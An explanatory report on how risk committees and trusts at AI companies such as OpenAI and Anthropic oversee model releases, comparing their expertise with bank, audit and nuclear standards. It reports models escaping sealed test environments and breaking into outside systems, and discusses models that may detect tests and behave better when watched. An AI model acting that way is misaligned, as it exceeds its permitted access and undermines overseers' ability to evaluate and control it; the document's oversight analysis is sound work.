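# Expertise and independence requirements for risk and ethics committees at AI companies

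## What risk and ethics committees at AI companies do

Companies set up risk committees and ethics committees to question decisions that managers would otherwise make alone. At AI companies, a risk committee usually consists of company directors, who oversee how the company assesses and limits the dangers of its systems. An ethics committee reviews whether research, products or uses are acceptable. Its members often come from outside the company and often can only advise. The best-known oversight bodies at AI companies are recent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, formed its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, and Alphabet, the parent of Google, added a risk committee to its board in October 2025.

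One of the hardest questions for such a committee is whether to release a model whose test results are ambiguous. Suppose a company wants to launch a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in two weeks. It has run safety evaluations, which test whether the model can or does behave dangerously and whether its safeguards work. In three of 200 runs, the model escaped its sealed test environment and reached the internet. The model meets the company's written criteria, and the engineers believe they have fixed the fault, but they have had time to repeat only some of the runs.

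An outside member of the committee hears all this in a half-hour briefing. To judge it, she needs to know what the model did in those three runs, how hard the testers tried to provoke it, and whether the repair removed the cause or just the symptom. She would also want to know whether the testers agree with the summary on the slide. She must also be free to say "not yet" to the chief executive without risking her income, her shares or her next appointment. Few people have both the knowledge and the freedom, because those who know most about frontier models tend to work for, or have ties to, the companies that build them.

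AI companies do face decisions of this kind. The BBC reported that OpenAI cancelled the release of a model on 28 September 2026 over safety concerns (cited in MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026). A day later, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

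### Four kinds of body

A company's board oversees the company and chooses its chief executive. Shareholders normally elect the board's members, called directors, and can remove them. Executives are senior managers who run all or part of the business from day to day and ultimately answer to the board. A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors may legally balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which gives their directors room to put safety ahead of profit. But as Anthropic concedes in explaining its own structure, this form does not make directors answerable to the public, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them.

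Companies have added four sorts of body to this basic arrangement, and the four differ a good deal in what they can stop.

A board committee is a small group of directors assigned a subject by the full board. It can question executives, request documents and, if the board or a legal agreement has given it the power, block decisions. A trust that appoints directors sits above the board. Its trustees choose who is on the board and can replace directors who neglect safety, but they do not decide whether to release a particular model. An internal safety group consists of managers and researchers, who see the test results first and probably understand them best, but they work for the executive they advise. An external advisory ethics board is outside the chain of command. Its members are typically academics, lawyers or campaigners, and the company chooses which questions to ask them and whether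 to follow their advice. If the company ignores them, they can resign or criticize it publicly as far as their confidentiality agreements allow.

The most drastic step a board can take is to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board did so on 17 November 2023, when it removed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with the directors. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were on their way out. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety, so the episode is a poor test of safety oversight. It still suggests that a body with full legal authority can be forced to back down within a week if staff and investors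 side with the executive.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's safety committee began by making recommendations to the company's board. One of its first tasks was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety and security processes. In September 2024, OpenAI adopted its recommendations and announced that it would become an independent oversight committee of the board. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee also receives regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release, meets representatives of the safety and security teams, and approves the framework that sets the criteria for a launch. Together with the full board, it can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. The chair was Zico Kolter, who headed the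 machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members at the time were a technology chief executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. By then, the committee had reviewed the launch criteria and test results for one model, o1.

The powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee grew in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls that company. It owns 26% of the shares and can appoint and remove every director. The committee sits within the nonprofit. Under a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general, as Stokel-Walker describes it, the committee can require changes to safety procedures, up to halting the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. It could therefore act in a case much like the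 imaginary one above, where a model passes the written criteria but a member suspects that the criteria missed something.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written procedure for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The oversight committee checks that decision but does not make it. In practice, this seems to mean that a launch goes ahead unless the committee steps in, and it can step in only if it has heard of the problem in time and understood it. The committee therefore depends heavily on briefings from the same leadership whose decision it is checking.

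Many directors of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some allowance for this. Kolter serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer with access to its papers. It is hard to judge from outside how the committee uses its powers because, as Aprill points out, companies do not have to publish much about how they govern themselves.

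### Anthropic's trust and its board committee

Anthropic placed its main safeguard above the board, in the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic phased in this right over several years, and it now covers four of the seven seats. Anthropic must also notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law thinks the founders' part in that choice could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

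When Anthropic announced the trust, it wrote that it expected the board to make the important decisions and the trustees to focus on long-range issues, such as whether the company's leaders have an incentive to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks. The trust does not rule on individual models. Shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees, and the required majority rises as the trust's power grows. Anthropic called the design an experiment and said it was not ready to present it as an example to others.

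Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 showed that its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not appoint. The board also has a safety and risk committee. A Reuters report on the filing, carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL, names its two members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. According to the same report, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules because the trust, which limits investors' influence, controls most board seats. The company is therefore exempt from having an independent committee for nominating directors, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, on that committee.

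Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for Anthropic's board to make the final decision on a model with doubtful test results. At OpenAI, a signed memorandum names the committee responsible and specifies its power. Anthropic's trustees could respond to a reckless release by replacing a majority of the directors. That is a more severe sanction than a delay, but it is much slower and would be hard to use against a launch two weeks away.

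### The White House accord

Until autumn 2026, each company designed these bodies for itself. Then Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed testing incidents of their own. These accidents led to a common commitment. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI).

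*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. xAI is now part of SpaceX (Asianet Newsable, *Mag 7 Voices*), so later lists include SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon sent their leaders to the White House lunch but did not sign.

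The text fills one page, with a second for signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
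2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the other layers, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties, supervising agency or certification system, and Business Standard notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. Mascellino, Mondaq and Business Standard each go through the text layer by layer. None of them reports a definition of "independent" for the board committee, a requirement that its members understand AI, or a power to delay a release. On those accounts,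 a company could satisfy this fourth layer with a committee of retired executives who have no experience with safety evaluations. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety". Semafor and Politico reported that Zuckerberg, who heads one of those companies, helped write it.

At first there were no deadlines. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December 2026 and set some. By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards. They "will aim to" have the independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance with the accord, a softer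 wording than the other deadlines have.

The auditor arrives up to a month before the committee needs to meet, so at a company without a suitable committee, managers may well choose the auditor on whose reports the committee will depend. In financial auditing, by contrast, the committee chooses the auditor. At Alphabet, for example, the board's audit committee selects, hires and pays the outside auditors, according to the company's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), which is sent to shareholders before their annual vote.

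### Which committees the other signatories might use

OpenAI and Anthropic have committees that could take on the fourth layer. CNA's account of the December meeting does not identify the committee that Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX will use.

Alphabet at least has a plausible candidate. Its proxy statement, which predates the accord, describes a Risk and Compliance Committee that oversees the company's main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. On paper the committee has strong information rights, since it can investigate what it sees fit and has full access to Alphabet's books, records, facilities and employees. But the description of its duties does not single out AI. The committee was formed in October and met once in 2025. Its three members (Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington) also make up the entire audit committee, which met thirteen times that year.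 All three qualify as independent under the rules of Nasdaq and the US securities regulator. Nasdaq also requires every audit committee member to be able to read a financial statement. Alphabet mentions no equivalent requirement for the risk committee, such as being able to read a safety evaluation.

One shareholder asked Alphabet to write oversight of AI into its audit committee's charter. In the supporting statement, which appears in the investor network PRI's database entry *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the shareholder argued that the charter leaves it unclear whether the board formally oversees serious AI risks at all. The shareholder also claimed that Alphabet removed civil and human rights from its committees' duties in October 2025, and listed companies, including Microsoft and Cisco, that have assigned AI to a board committee.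 The request won 3.73% of the vote in 2026, at a company whose founders hold about half the votes.

### The EU Code of Practice

European rules give more detail on what an oversight body needs. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary like the accord, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is legally binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

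Under that chapter, a developer can meet its commitment by assigning oversight of its risk management to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. The chapter also assigns the support and monitoring of risk management to an executive who does not run the core business, such as research or product development. The people with these responsibilities are to have appropriate resources, which the Code lists as staff, money, access to information and computing power. Computing power is the most unusual of these for a board committee. With computing power and staff who know how to use it, the outside member in the imaginary case could have the three bad runs repeated before the launch instead of taking the engineers' word that the fault is gone.

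## Which fields and what experience a risk committee needs

A committee with the staff and computing power to repeat the three bad runs still needs someone who knows how many repeats to order and under what conditions. The decisions that reach the committee suggest what else its members must know. The four main ones are whether to release a model, whether employees may use it inside the company before then, how tightly to guard it against theft, and what to do after something has gone wrong.

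| Decision | Question a member must be able to ask | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Would these tests have caught the behaviour if the model were capable of it? | Machine learning and evaluation methods |
| Release | How much can we conclude from this many clean runs? | Statistics |
| Release | Could the model have recognised the test and behaved better because of it? | Misalignment |
| Release | Would the model's answers get a novice past the hard steps in making a weapon, or only repeat a textbook? | Biology and chemistry |
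| Internal use | What could the model reach from inside our systems, and who would notice if it misused that access? | Misalignment, cybersecurity |
| Internal use | If this safeguard fails, which others fail with it? | Safety engineering and risk management |
| Security level | Who could steal the model's weights, and what would the theft cost them? | Cybersecurity |
| Incident | Did the repair remove the cause, and does the same fault exist elsewhere? | Safety engineering and risk management |
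| Incident | Whom must we tell, and by when? | Law |
| All four | Can this committee stop the plan, and who chose the facts in front of us? | Company governance |

A misaligned model can pursue unintended aims while appearing to behave well. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Companies have tended to give ethics committees the separate question of whether a safe use is acceptable.

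Few people know more than two or three of these fields well, and in practice their questions overlap. In the imaginary launch, the model escaped in three of 200 runs, a rate of 1.5%. Suppose the engineers have since done 40 runs with the repaired model and seen no escapes. If the repair did nothing, the chance of 40 clean runs in a row would still be 0.985^40, or about 55%. To push that chance below 5%, the engineers would need about 200 clean runs. A committee member who remembers a first course in statistics can do this calculation and ask why the engineers did only 40 runs, rather than just whether the model is fixed.

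The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the new tests are as demanding as the ones in which the model escaped. A statistician might not know how to check these assumptions. If the engineers reused the same tasks with the same wording, they may have shown only that the model no longer escapes by that particular route. If the model can detect that it is being tested, even 2,000 clean runs would be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Someone who has worked with frontier models would probably raise both points, while a cybersecurity specialist would want to know what the model could have reached after escaping.

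### How deep the knowledge has to go

A list of fields is not much use without some indication of how much expertise members need in each, because "knowing about AI" covers everything from reading the news to training models. Three abilities are worth separating: following a briefing, finding the flaw in a report, and designing a test that is missing.

A member who can follow a briefing understands the terms, what the company's written criteria require and what is at stake if the presenter is right. In the imaginary case, she understands that the model left a sealed environment and that this is serious. She can tell when a manager has not answered her question, but not when a confident answer is wrong.

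A member who can find the flaw in a report reads the same papers and might notice, for example, that 40 runs are too few, that the engineers reused the old tasks, or that the testers spent only an afternoon trying to provoke the model when a determined attacker would spend a month. She doesn't need to have run this test, but she must have seen enough evaluations, including bad ones, to know where they usually go wrong.

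Designing the missing test, an experiment that would settle the matter, is specialist work that takes days. The designer might run the original and repaired versions side by side on fresh tasks that offer several ways out and contain no cues that they are a test. The designer would set the number of runs and the pass mark in advance, and would ask someone outside the repair team to score the results.

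All members need to be able to follow a briefing in every field on the list, because a member who cannot follow the evidence can only vote on whether she trusts the presenter. At least one member also has to be able to find flaws in a safety evaluation. The committee should often hire a specialist to help with this, but a specialist sees only what the committee sends, so a member must first suspect that a report needs a closer look. If the company's models could do severe harm in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the committee also needs at least one member with this level of expertise in each relevant field. Legal expertise is easier to hire, since an outside firm can answer most of the legal questions without knowing how the tests work.

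The committee can leave test design mostly to its staff and outside evaluators. But the people who are best at finding flaws have usually designed evaluations themselves, so a committee looking for that skill will tend to recruit evaluation designers. This makes the pool of candidates considerably smaller.

### What banks, auditors and nuclear plants require

Regulators in older industries have had to put similar judgements into words. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress required large banks to have risk committees, and the Federal Reserve set out the details in Regulation YY. Under its *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), the committee at a bank holding company with assets of $100 billion or more must include at least one member with "experience in identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures of large, complex financial firms". An independent director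 must chair the committee. The company must also employ a chief risk officer with the same kind of experience, who reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive.

The original, stricter draft would have required an expert who had developed risk-management practices, measured risks and tested controls, all at banks or similar firms (Federal Reserve, 2014). Commenters replied that there were not enough such people and that nobody could be expected to have done everything on the list. The regulator then defined the required experience more broadly. At publicly traded banks with assets between $10 billion and $50 billion, but not at bigger ones, it also agreed to count experience from outside finance, such as a senior post at a large industrial company with a high risk profile. Only one committee member needs the experience, but the regulator expects all members to have an "understanding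 of risk management principles and practices relevant to the company", and expects more of members at banks whose failure would do more damage. It declined to make continuing training compulsory.

An AI version of the rule would require one member with experience in identifying, assessing and managing the risks of frontier models. The management experience would be the hardest to find. Many academics have identified and assessed such risks, but nearly everyone who has managed them, with a launch date and a budget at stake, did so as an employee of a developer.

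The bank rule also shows that a loose definition lets many kinds of experience qualify. Bank Director's *What's a Risk Expert?* discusses a similar proposal from another US bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which called for a member experienced in managing risks "commensurate with" the bank's size and complexity. The article says this "doesn't exactly nail it down" and that few large banks have formal risk-management experience on their boards. If so, many banks must be satisfying the existing rule with people whom a risk manager would not consider risk managers.

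American audit law specifies more exactly what the expert must be able to do. Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a run of accounting scandals, made listed companies disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert and, if not, explain why. The SEC (2003), the US securities regulator, then defined the expert by five attributes, all of which one person must have. Each attribute has a fairly natural counterpart for safety evaluations.

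| What an audit committee financial expert must have | A possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Understanding of accounting principles and financial statements | Understanding of how developers train and test frontier models, and of the reports they write about the results |
| Ability to assess how the company applies those principles to estimates, accruals and reserves | Ability to assess claims that rest on judgement, such as "the model cannot do this" |
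| Experience preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating statements of comparable complexity, or actively supervising people who do | Experience designing, running, checking or analysing evaluations of comparable complexity, or actively supervising people who do |
| Understanding of internal controls for financial reporting | Understanding of the monitoring, access limits and reporting lines that should catch a dangerous model |
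| Understanding of what an audit committee does | Understanding of what a risk committee can demand, delay and refuse |

The second attribute probably matters most. Accruals and reserves are sums that a company enters in its accounts before it knows the true cost, so they depend on managers' judgement, and a manager who wants to report better results can skew them. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability is similarly an estimate, based on a limited set of tests, and the people who make it often want to launch the model.

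The third attribute drew the most complaints. In the draft, only people who had prepared or audited accounts could qualify. The SEC added those who analyse or evaluate them, reasoning that investors and analysts read accounts with "a healthy dose of skepticism" and would question managers well. By the same reasoning, an AI company could count a researcher who has spent years scrutinising other people's evaluations without building a frontier model. A chief executive who ran operations but had little to do with the accounts would probably not qualify under the SEC's rule, because supervision counts only if the supervisor helped to work through the accounting problems. A degree without experience is not enough either. An AI company that applied the same standard could not call someone an expert merely for having run a technology business.

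In its review plan for quality assurance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2015) expects the manager of a plant's quality programme to have a degree in engineering or a related science and four years of related experience, including two in a nuclear plant and one in a supervisory or management role. The manager also needs a year's experience checking quality. A lead auditor must pass an examination and must normally have taken part in at least five audits within three years, including a nuclear audit in the past year. Senior management can excuse a capable quality manager from the formal minimums but must document the decision.

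These standards are for staff and auditors, who do not sit on an oversight board. But a lead auditor's job is to find flaws in other people's work, and an AI risk committee needs at least one member to do the same. A comparable test might require five safety evaluations in three years, including one of a frontier model within the past year. In AI, that recent evaluation would probably matter more than the other four, because a member who last examined a model in 2024 would have learned on systems that behave quite differently from today's.

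Nuclear plants also have safety review boards, whose members examine serious events, equipment failures and proposed design changes. Holtec, the company behind the Palisades plant in Michigan, describes its board as a mix of senior technical experts and executives from inside and outside the operating organisation. All three people it lists have spent much of their careers running nuclear businesses. Michael Rencheck was chief executive of the Canadian operator Bruce Power. Edward Callan managed a plant and, at different times, directed its operations, maintenance and engineering. Joel Gebbie was chief nuclear officer of American Electric Power and has worked with other plants' review boards. An AI company that copied this would fill its committee with people who had run training, testing and deployment at other frontier developers. The nuclear industry can recruit from decades of retired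 plant managers, whereas most people with equivalent AI experience still work for a competitor or hold shares in one.

Congress went further for two federal nuclear boards and required expertise of every member. Under the U.S. Code's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, all five members must be "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety". Under the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board*, each member must be "eminent in a field of science or engineering", and the members together must cover the relevant disciplines. Nobody who works for the Department of Energy or its nuclear waste contractors can join. The president picks the board's 11 part-time members from candidates nominated by the National Academy of Sciences. The board lists its people by field, including nuclear risk assessment, materials science, hydrology and emergency management.

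Under the bank and audit rules, the company's own board decides who counts as an expert. If directors know little about AI, they will find it hard to tell a real specialist from someone who only talks like one, and they may well ask the chief executive for names. Having a scientific academy nominate candidates would avoid both problems.

The bank and audit rules probably require only one expert because they apply to directors, who have a whole company to oversee. The nuclear boards exist only to review technical work. An AI risk committee's members are mostly directors with the usual duties, but they review material that looks much more like a reactor's event reports than a bank's quarterly accounts.

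### Who sits on the committees at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two changes to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee affected its expertise. When Zico Kolter joined in August 2024, OpenAI (2024) listed the other members as four outside directors, the chief executive Sam Altman and some of the company's technical experts. A month later the committee became independent, and Fortune (2024) named only four members: Kolter, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. OpenAI had removed Altman from the body that checks his decisions, but it had also removed the people who knew its models best, leaving Kolter as the only AI researcher on the committee.

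Kolter was a strong choice for that position because he studies robustness, meaning whether a model keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to make it fail. In 2023 his team showed that an automated search could find ways past the safeguards on large language models, which is close to what a safety evaluation has to do. Still, the committee relied heavily on him. Fortune (2025) reported that it still had four members in November 2025, including Nakasone, and that OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general named no individuals except Kolter and the attorney general.

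Paul Christiano became its second specialist in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and evaluated frontier models for the US government at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He would come closer than most to meeting a test of recent practice like the nuclear industry's. But he is keeping his government post and will recuse himself from all model evaluations there because of the conflict of interest, so he gives up some of the work that kept his knowledge current.

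Anthropic has chosen differently. Its safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, and neither has a published background in machine learning. Narasimhan is a physician-scientist who worked on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis programmes before running Novartis, according to Anthropic's announcement of his appointment. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and then White House deputy chief of staff, according to Anthropic.

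Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its other members include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. In October 2026, CNA reported that Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist at Harvard, had joined them. Stubbs belonged to one of the teams that discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

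The table below matches these people to the fields. It includes D'Angelo and Seligman because they are on the 2024 list. A dash means that none of the published biographies shows a career in that field, though people may know more than a short biography suggests.

| Field | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and evaluation methods | Kolter, Christiano | – | – |
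| Misalignment | Christiano, Kolter | – | – |
| Cybersecurity | Nakasone (former head of US Cyber Command) | – | Fontaine in part (national security) |
| Biology and chemistry | – | Narasimhan | Shah in part (global health) |
| Statistics | Kolter, Christiano (through research) | Narasimhan (through drug development) | Stubbs (through experimental physics) |
| Safety engineering and risk management | Nakasone in part (military command) | Narasimhan (medicines), Liddell in part (finance) | Bernanke in part (the financial system) |
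| Law | Seligman | – | – |
| Company governance | Seligman, D'Angelo | Liddell, Narasimhan | Bernanke, Shah |

The two committees have almost opposite gaps. OpenAI's could probably find the flaws in a weak evaluation of a model's behaviour, but none of its members has an evident background in biology or chemistry, although the White House accord lists biological and chemical threats among those companies must control. Anthropic's has a physician who could question a biological assessment, but no one who has visibly worked on how to test a model. The lack of testing experience is the worse gap for the imaginary launch. If Narasimhan and Liddell wanted a fellow director to explain the three escapes, they might well turn to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose company is waiting to launch.

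Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, makes a related criticism of the trust. After reading Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, he wrote that the trust still looks "like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' biographies make this hard to dispute, but how much it matters depends on the trust's job. If the trustees mainly choose directors, they largely need experience of running institutions, and Bernanke has more of that than almost anyone. But they also have to judge whether a candidate would recognise a dangerous model, and CNA says they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks. A trustee who had worked on AI safety would help with both tasks. The criticism seems to apply more strongly to the two-person board committee, which is much closer to the test results.

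Anthropic's own case for Narasimhan is that he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in what its president, Daniela Amodei, calls "one of the most regulated industries". This is a good argument, because drug companies regularly have to decide whether an ambiguous result is good enough to go on. They fix the size of a trial before it starts, compare the treatment with a control, and keep watching for harm after the product is on sale. Someone with those habits would probably ask "Why only 40?" even without any training in AI. Narasimhan has also worked in an industry where a regulator can refuse approval, which most technology executives have not.

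Some drug-industry experience does not carry over to AI. Drug regulators set the standard of evidence and check whether a company has met it, whereas AI companies still largely design and grade their own tests. A model, unlike a molecule, might also behave differently because it is being tested, so the habit of trusting a well-run trial could mislead. Under an AI version of the bank rule, Narasimhan would easily meet the standard for smaller banks, which accepts risk management experience from another demanding industry, but not the standard for the largest banks, which requires experience in the industry itself. Liddell would very likely qualify as a financial expert on an audit committee, but his published career does not show comparable expertise in safety evaluations.

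### Whether one AI expert is enough, or too many

Appointing an AI expert, the obvious remedy for a gap like Anthropic's, can backfire, according to Gesser, Juergens and Regner (2026) in *Board Oversight of AI*. They are partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and they are advising companies of all kinds that use AI, very few of which build frontier models.

The three lawyers say that few people combine deep knowledge of AI with the qualifications to be a director of a public company, and that those who do often have investments or business ties in the industry. Very few companies depend on AI so heavily that they need such a person, and a board that appoints one may face questions about why it has no expert on, say, cybersecurity or political risk. The lawyers' main worry is that other directors may defer to the expert, debate less, challenge managers less and, over time, stop trying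 to learn about AI. Even so, they do not think these problems should put companies off a candidate who would make an effective director.

The argument that few companies need an expert favors having one at Anthropic and OpenAI, which are clear examples of the few that do. The scarcity of experts is a more serious objection, but bank and audit regulators both heard it and neither abandoned the idea of an expert. In a close comparison from insurance, commenters told the SEC that hardly anyone understood insurers' reserves without having ties to a rival insurer. The SEC dropped the demand for experience with comparable reserves and accepted a general ability to assess such estimates. An AI company can similarly recruit from universities, government testing bodies and outside evaluators. OpenAI found Kolter at a university, and Christiano, though once an employee, came most recently from government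 work. The expert also doesn't have to be both a leading AI researcher and an experienced company director, since other members can supply the boardroom experience.

GARP (2024), the professional association for risk managers, published a proposal to bar former regulators from bank boards to keep regulators and banks separate. Such a ban might do little harm in banking, because thousands of people have managed risk at banks. A similar ban in AI would do more harm, because government testing is one of the few ways to get recent experience of frontier models without working for a developer.

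The concern that other members will defer to the expert is harder to answer. For nearly two years OpenAI's committee had one AI researcher among its four members, and the other three probably didn't often overrule him on technical points. But a committee with no expert has to defer to the managers who brief it, who are the people it is supposed to check. It is better to rely on someone who does not report to the chief executive. Banks offer some evidence on whether expert members improve decisions.

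Appointing a second expert from a different background seems to be the best protection against members deferring to a single expert. When Kolter and Christiano disagree about a test, the other members learn that the question is open and have to think it through themselves. A chair can also help by asking the non-specialists to speak first. The SEC tried to address deference with a legal provision that naming an expert neither adds to that person's duties nor reduces anyone else's. This should stop a director from arguing in court that the accounts were the expert's responsibility, but it can do little to make directors keep reading them.

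Gesser and colleagues also suggest that boards can manage without an expert by relying on executives and outside advisers. Under section 141(e) of the corporate code of Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, directors are "fully protected" if they rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. This protection covers only liability, so a committee that accepted the 40 clean runs in good faith could be legally blameless and still wrong about whether the model is safe. The lawyers give the chief technology officer as an example of someone on whom directors might rely. This seems fine for a company that buys an AI tool to sort invoices, but at a frontier developer it would mean asking one of the people behind the launch whether the launch should go ahead.

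Their claim that every director needs basic AI literacy is better supported. The GARP proposal goes much further. It would have regulators require risk committee members to have direct experience of bank risk management, and require at least one specialist each in credit risk, operational risk, technology and cyber risk, and market, interest-rate and liquidity risk. The remaining members would have relevant business experience. An AI committee on this pattern might have separate members for model evaluation, cybersecurity and biology, plus someone who had managed safety in another hazardous industry. That makes four specialists, not counting any for law or governance. Anthropic's committee has only two members, who could not cover all these fields even if both were exceptional.

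But spreading the fields across members has its own weakness. When companies asked the SEC to let an audit committee count as expert if its members collectively had the five attributes, the SEC refused, mainly because Congress had written "at least one member". For AI safety evaluations, there is also a practical reason to want one member with all the relevant expertise. The problem with the 40 clean runs was partly statistical and partly about how models behave in tests. If one member knows statistics and another knows models, each may assume that the other has checked.

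## Evidence from banks and Boeing on whether expert members help

Rules that require an expert, like those for banks and audit committees, are based on the assumption that a director who understands the risks will make the company more careful. After the 2008 financial crisis, many reformers blamed bank boards for knowing too little about finance. Researchers have since compared companies with more and fewer experts on their boards, and the results only partly support the assumption. Banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before the crisis and lost more during it. Outside banking, audit committees whose members knew the industry seem to have kept the accounts more honest. Researchers can't yet make the same comparison among frontier AI developers, because there are only a handful of these companies and their committees are at most a few years old.

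### Financial experts on bank boards

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk in the run-up to the crisis. These banks did slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it.

An earlier draft by the three researchers, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), covers commercial, savings and investment banks with more than $1 billion in assets, up to 322 of them a year, from 2003 to 2008. It counts directors as experts if they worked in a financial institution or had retired from one, held a finance job in another industry, taught a subject such as finance or accounting, or invested professionally. By this fairly generous definition, experts made up 22% of independent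 directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008, and more than a fifth of the banks had none. JPMorgan Chase had two among its twelve independent directors when the crisis began.

The average bank's shares fell by 40% in 2007 and 2008. They fell a further 5% at banks where the proportion of experts was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between a typical bank and the average). Controlling for each bank's property lending and sources of funding removed this link in the full sample, but not among the larger half of the banks. Before the crisis, large banks with more experts had also held less capital to absorb losses, but had not lent more on property.

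An expert can raise a bank's risks without being careless, because shareholders sometimes gain from a risk that costs other people more. Suppose a bank has $95 of insured deposits and $5 of its shareholders' money, and can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $10 or losing $15. The bet loses $2.50 on average, but the shareholders can lose only their $5, and the government's deposit insurance covers the other $10. On average, the shareholders therefore gain $2.50 and the insurer loses $5. A director who can't follow this arithmetic may refuse the bet out of nervousness, but one who can has a good reason to approve it if she thinks her job is to serve shareholders.

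Minton and colleagues think their results fit this explanation, but they cannot prove it. Banks with an appetite for risk may have recruited more financiers, and might have done even worse without them. In a 2012 version of the paper, Minton and colleagues ruled out the possibility that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would rubber-stamp their plans. The result also depends on how experts are defined. The 2010 draft mentions a study by Fernandes and Fich that measured expertise by directors' average years in banking and reached very different results. Kang, in *Board Structure, Director Expertise, and Advisory Role of Outside Directors*, calls the evidence on director expertise mixed, largely because a company's circumstances and choices shape its board structure.

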